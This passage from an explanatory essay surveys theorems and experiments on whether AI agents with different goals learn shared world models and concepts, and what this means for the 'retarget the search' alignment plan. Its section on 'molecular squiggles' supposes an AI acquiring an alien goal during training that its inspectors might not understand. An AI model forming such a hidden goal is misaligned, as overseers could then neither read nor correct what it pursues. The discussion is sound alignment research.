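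*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can choose actions at random. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still has to learn about its environment. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences, are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

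The extension also covers agents that can't fully observe the current state, even if every state looks the same to them. Whether this removes the need for similar senses depends on how the goals are defined. Cifuentes defines them by the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. It only has to work out which option is more likely and then move at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Harwood's condition on senses therefore still has some force for agents that judge success by their own observations.

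### The same amount of information about different things

Harwood's own theorem is about agents with a single goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing the best way to act in it. The environment has n states, with m actions available in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. The observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

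The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits for any reward that varies from state to state. This holds whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, a total that discounts later rewards, or its long-run average reward.

The proof first shows that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. It then shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where a different policy is best. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the environments into mⁿ equal groups, and learning which group the real environment belongs to gives the observer log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

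With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so learning which one is optimal gives 3 bits of information, which only narrows the possible environments to an eighth. A full description of the environment takes 12 numbers, because there are six combinations of state and action, and each needs two probabilities (the third follows, since they add up to one).

Harwood and colleagues don't compare what information the bits carry for different goals, but their set-up allows a short calculation that does. Suppose agent C gets a reward if it is in state 1 after one step, and agent D gets one if it is in state 2. The theorem covers one-step rewards as long as the agent could start in any state. Here is one possible environment, with the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

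| Current state | Action a | Action b | C's choice | D's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | a | b |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | b | b |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | b | a |

C's policy shows which action is more likely to lead to state 1 from each starting state, and D's policy shows the same for state 2. Switching from action b to action a changes the probabilities of reaching the three states by amounts that add up to zero, so two of the probabilities change in one direction and the third changes in the other. Each pair of destinations is equally likely to be the pair that changes in the same direction, so C and D choose the same action in any given starting state with probability 1/3. As a result, the two policies share only about 0.25 of the 3 bits of information that each contains.

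The calculation also shows how an agent that looks one step ahead can reveal 3 bits here, even though Richens and colleagues could get no useful limits from such agents. C's choice in state 1 shows that action a is more likely than action b to lead there, but either probability could still be almost anything.

This example favours Harwood. C and D live in the same environment, see the same things and act perfectly, yet they need to know mostly different facts. But each has one goal and looks only one step ahead, unlike the general-purpose agents Wentworth has in mind. Their environment is also unusually patternless, because an action's effect in one state gives no information about its effect in any other. In a world with regularities, such as an action that always moves the agent to the left, C and D could both benefit from learning the same rule.

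None of the three theorems limits an agent's memory or computing power. Bob can store information about every molecule, and the agents in the other two theorems can have tables of any size. Wentworth's claim about reasoning that is correct and takes little computation depends on agents having such limits. Proving it would require showing that agents with limited resources, pursuing many goals in a world with regularities, do worse unless they represent that world's natural latents.

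## What does the dispute mean for alignment plans that rely on shared concepts?

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a plan that he calls "retarget the search". It assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, a part that takes in a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. If so, engineers wouldn't need to train the right goal into the AI. They could look inside it and replace whatever goal the search already has. Roughly, the plan goes like this:

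1. Researchers develop a theory of natural abstractions good enough to tell them what to look for inside a neural network.
2. They use it to find the AI's own concept of whatever they want to aim at, such as human wellbeing.
3. They find the search process and the place where it reads its goal.
4. They write in a new goal, stated in the AI's own concepts.

The third step depends little on shared concepts. It requires a search process with a separable goal, which the AI may lack even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The other steps do need some convergence between human and AI concepts, but a weaker form than Harwood denies. The AI only has to have the few human concepts that appear in the new goal, in a form that researchers can find, and it could use thousands of alien concepts for everything else.

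Those few concepts have to match very closely, though. Suppose an AI's concept of a thriving person agrees with the human one in 99.9% of situations. That is close enough for conversation, but if the search compares a million plans, about 1,000 of them might lead to situations that the AI misjudges, and the plan with the highest score could easily be one of those.

Harwood's post doesn't discuss any of this, but Soto had raised it in his conversation with Wentworth.

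### An AI that cares about molecular squiggles

Soto worried that an AI might acquire a strange goal during training, such as one about "molecular squiggles". Some of its concepts would then change to track molecules, and researchers inspecting the AI might not understand them. Researchers could check the AI's concepts throughout training, but they might need a trillion checks if concepts depend strongly enough on goals. Soto doubted that the dependence was that strong. He also thought some dependence could help. If human-scale tasks give an AI human-scale concepts, it may struggle to form an alien goal, or it may pursue one so badly that further training removes it.

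Wentworth's answer relies on his argument about general-purpose capability. He thinks he could understand the squiggle concept once he paid attention to it. He also thinks the broadly relevant abstractions a general AI tracks will probably include most general properties of humans, though not the details of particular people. The second point matters more for retargeting, because the new goal will be about people rather than squiggles.

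A commenter on the conversation was less sure about the first point. Someone learning a concept from the world has a goal that guides what to observe, but someone who finds a concept inside another mind may not know what it is for, and may first have to learn the many other concepts it depends on. Wentworth himself had said elsewhere that an AI with enough hardware might use abstractions that can't fit in a human brain. The commenter also thought engineers would probably need to identify the AI's old goal, or they wouldn't know what to overwrite or what else they might break.

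### Electrons, liberty and human values

Some kinds of concepts are more likely to be shared than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic about alignment than Wentworth, but he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects noticeable overlap in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, but much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort.

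The things people care about are a harder case. McDougall's 2021 summary reported that Wentworth was about 70% confident that many systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth corrected this in a comment, saying that his 70% was for both the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and the inputs to human values being natural abstractions, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. Liberty is one possible input. People disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, but they could hardly argue about this if they didn't share the concept of liberty.

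Wentworth is less sure whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction. Values can differ widely between cultures, and he said this was the main kind of argument that made him think they aren't.

An AI could learn unnatural concepts anyway if it has to predict people. The commenter who worried about towers of concepts gave the example of "kosher". Perhaps nobody outside Judaism would come up with it, but an AI that models human behaviour has a reason to learn it, just as system A has a reason to learn "outer rim" when it shares a board with B. Yudkowsky's example is similar, since an AI can learn what *people* find easy. This helps with finding concepts, but handing a concept to a powerful search requires more precision than predicting what people value.

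### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. These numbers aren't directly comparable between networks, but researchers can compare which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, if a vision model represents pictures of a heron and a stork similarly, they can check whether a language model represents the captions similarly too. Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia, and found that the similarities in more capable language models matched those in vision models more closely.

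Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of that trend came from how it was measured. On some measures, networks that use longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, which raises their scores because researchers usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings to estimate how each pair of networks would score by chance, then corrected the scores.

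They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. On linear CKA, which compares similarities across the whole set of inputs, the correlation between a language model's capability and how closely it matched vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on a measure that counts only how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

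*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all 1,024 inputs with the shortest possible tree of links, then counted how many links two models shared. This count also rose with capability. But when they weighted the links by how well their lengths matched, so that a 10% mismatch reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the score fell to 35% of its original value. The same weighting reduced the neighbour score to 39%.

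The shared structure may also be coarse. A heron's ten nearest neighbours might be other birds in a set of a thousand pictures, but herons in the same pose in a set of a million. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement collapses as the number of inputs grows, unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion. Agreement also falls when images and texts no longer match one to one.

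Coarse agreement is more encouraging for the second step of retargeting than for the fourth. It could help researchers find roughly where a concept is, but it's weak evidence that the concept will remain reliable when a search optimises for it.

### Same maze, different abstractions

Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many ways at once. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, ran a test much closer to Harwood's thought experiments. They trained two networks to navigate a simulated maze with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. Both networks had the same layers up to the output, saw the same overhead pictures and received the same reward for reaching the goal.

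Both networks solved the maze, but they differed in their reinforcement learning algorithm, the procedure by which an agent learns from rewards. One used DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the agent's choice of action directly.

DQN gave similar representations to positions that play the same role in the maze, such as matching points in two mirror-image branches. PPO grouped positions by their best action. These groupings are very different, since only 5% of the pairs of positions that share a best action also match by symmetry. Across all pairs, 30% share a best action and 2.4% match by symmetry.

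DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO doesn't. To check whether this explained the difference in their groupings, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm on a smaller maze. It estimates rewards as DQN does but learns from fresh experience as PPO does, and its groupings resembled DQN's. The difference therefore probably comes from what each algorithm learns to estimate.

This is good evidence for Harwood's claim about selection pressure, because the agents had the same world, senses and goal but still formed different abstractions. It's weaker evidence against Wentworth, because each agent learned one maze and one goal, and he expects narrow agents to use only a few abstractions. Halvagal and colleagues also measured which positions each network represents as similar, so the symmetry could still be present in PPO's network in a less prominent form.

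They also tested a more general system, the language model Qwen2.5-72B. It grouped positions in a small maze by best action no matter how they described the maze. When they drew the maze as a tree, it clearly grouped positions by symmetry as well. This is roughly what one would expect from Wentworth's general-purpose agents, though the result comes from only one model and one small task.

### Changing only the goal

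Harwood's pixel game changes the goal, which is different from changing the algorithm. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, came fairly close to testing the effect of a changed goal, using agents that drive a simulated racing car. They varied the colour of the grass, the car's speed and the available controls. They then attached the part of one agent that interprets the picture to the part of another that chooses actions. The combined agents could handle mixtures of scenery and task that no agent had trained on.

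So what an agent learns to see for one driving task can be useful for another. But changing the speed or controls is different from changing the reward. Ricciardi and colleagues also made the parts easier to combine by using networks that represent each picture by its similarity to a set of reference pictures. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a simpler method that translates between the agents' representations after training. This method works for moderate changes but may fail when tasks have drastically different rewards.

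Among vision models, the training objective does seem to matter. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 models on 23 sets of images to see whether models with similar representations on one set also had similar representations on another. The objective (such as labelling images or matching them to text) affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, many pairs of models performed well with quite different representations. However, models with different objectives also tended to have different training data, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either.

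Two other results support Wentworth's idea that broad tasks lead agents to learn about the world. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent trained only on reward in the game Crafter learned when it could collect a diamond and that food and water affect its health. An agent's estimates of future reward don't generally determine a unique environment, but *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) hypothesizes that they do if the agent has trained on a rich enough set of goals. In practice, its method recovered accurate world models from agents trained on very few goals. Neither result shows whether agents with different goals form the same concepts.

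None of these experiments changes only the reward, but such a test looks feasible. Researchers could train copies of one network with the same algorithm and environment but different rewards, then look for each agent's concepts in the others. Harwood's board would be a poor environment because it has no natural latents, but a maze might work. They could then train more agents on many goals each, with no goals shared between agents. If those agents still had very different concepts, that would count against Wentworth's view.

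### Models that learn from people

The disagreement is over why different networks learn similar representations. Deep learning theorists take the similarity itself seriously. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes common representations in its list of universal phenomena.

One objection from 2026 is that vision and language models converge on a human record of the world. People choose what to photograph, use cameras designed for human eyes, and write about it in human categories. Satellite images and medical scans give a model a wider view, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis that fits this objection, in which models may converge on the structure that generates their *observations*,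 which could all come from one human point of view.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) goes further and attributes the similarity that remains between trained language models to shared architecture and data. It reports that untrained models are more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, so a high score needn't come from learning. But the similarity between trained models may not be left over from before training, because training may destroy one kind of similarity and create another.

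*Representing Beauty* (2025) cites evidence that deep networks and human brains arrive at similar representations, in reply to the claim that shared datasets or architectures fully explain convergence. This is a reasonable reply about architecture, since brains are built very differently from these networks. It is less convincing about data, since any human point of view in the training data comes from human brains.

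A better reply is that people don't make up the regularities in their data. Human interests may explain why training data includes more herons than plankton, but not why long legs, a long beak and a habit of standing in shallow water tend to go together. A model that learns this pattern has learned something about herons, even if people chose the pictures. But a mind with other senses or goals might still group animals differently, and Harwood and Wentworth disagree about whether it would.

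Similarity between today's models can't settle the dispute. Models would learn the concept "heron" from people whether people have it because the world leads capable minds to it or because of their particular eyes and interests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need systems that learn without human labels or human-selected scenes, perhaps from sonar or simulated physics, and that have different goals from people.

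If an AI learns mostly from human data, retargeting may not depend much on whether Wentworth or Harwood is right, because the AI has a reason to learn human concepts either way. The dispute matters more if later training relies on the AI's own experience. On Wentworth's account, the AI should keep the natural concepts because they remain useful for many goals, whereas on Harwood's it could lose them as its senses, pressures and goals become less like ours.
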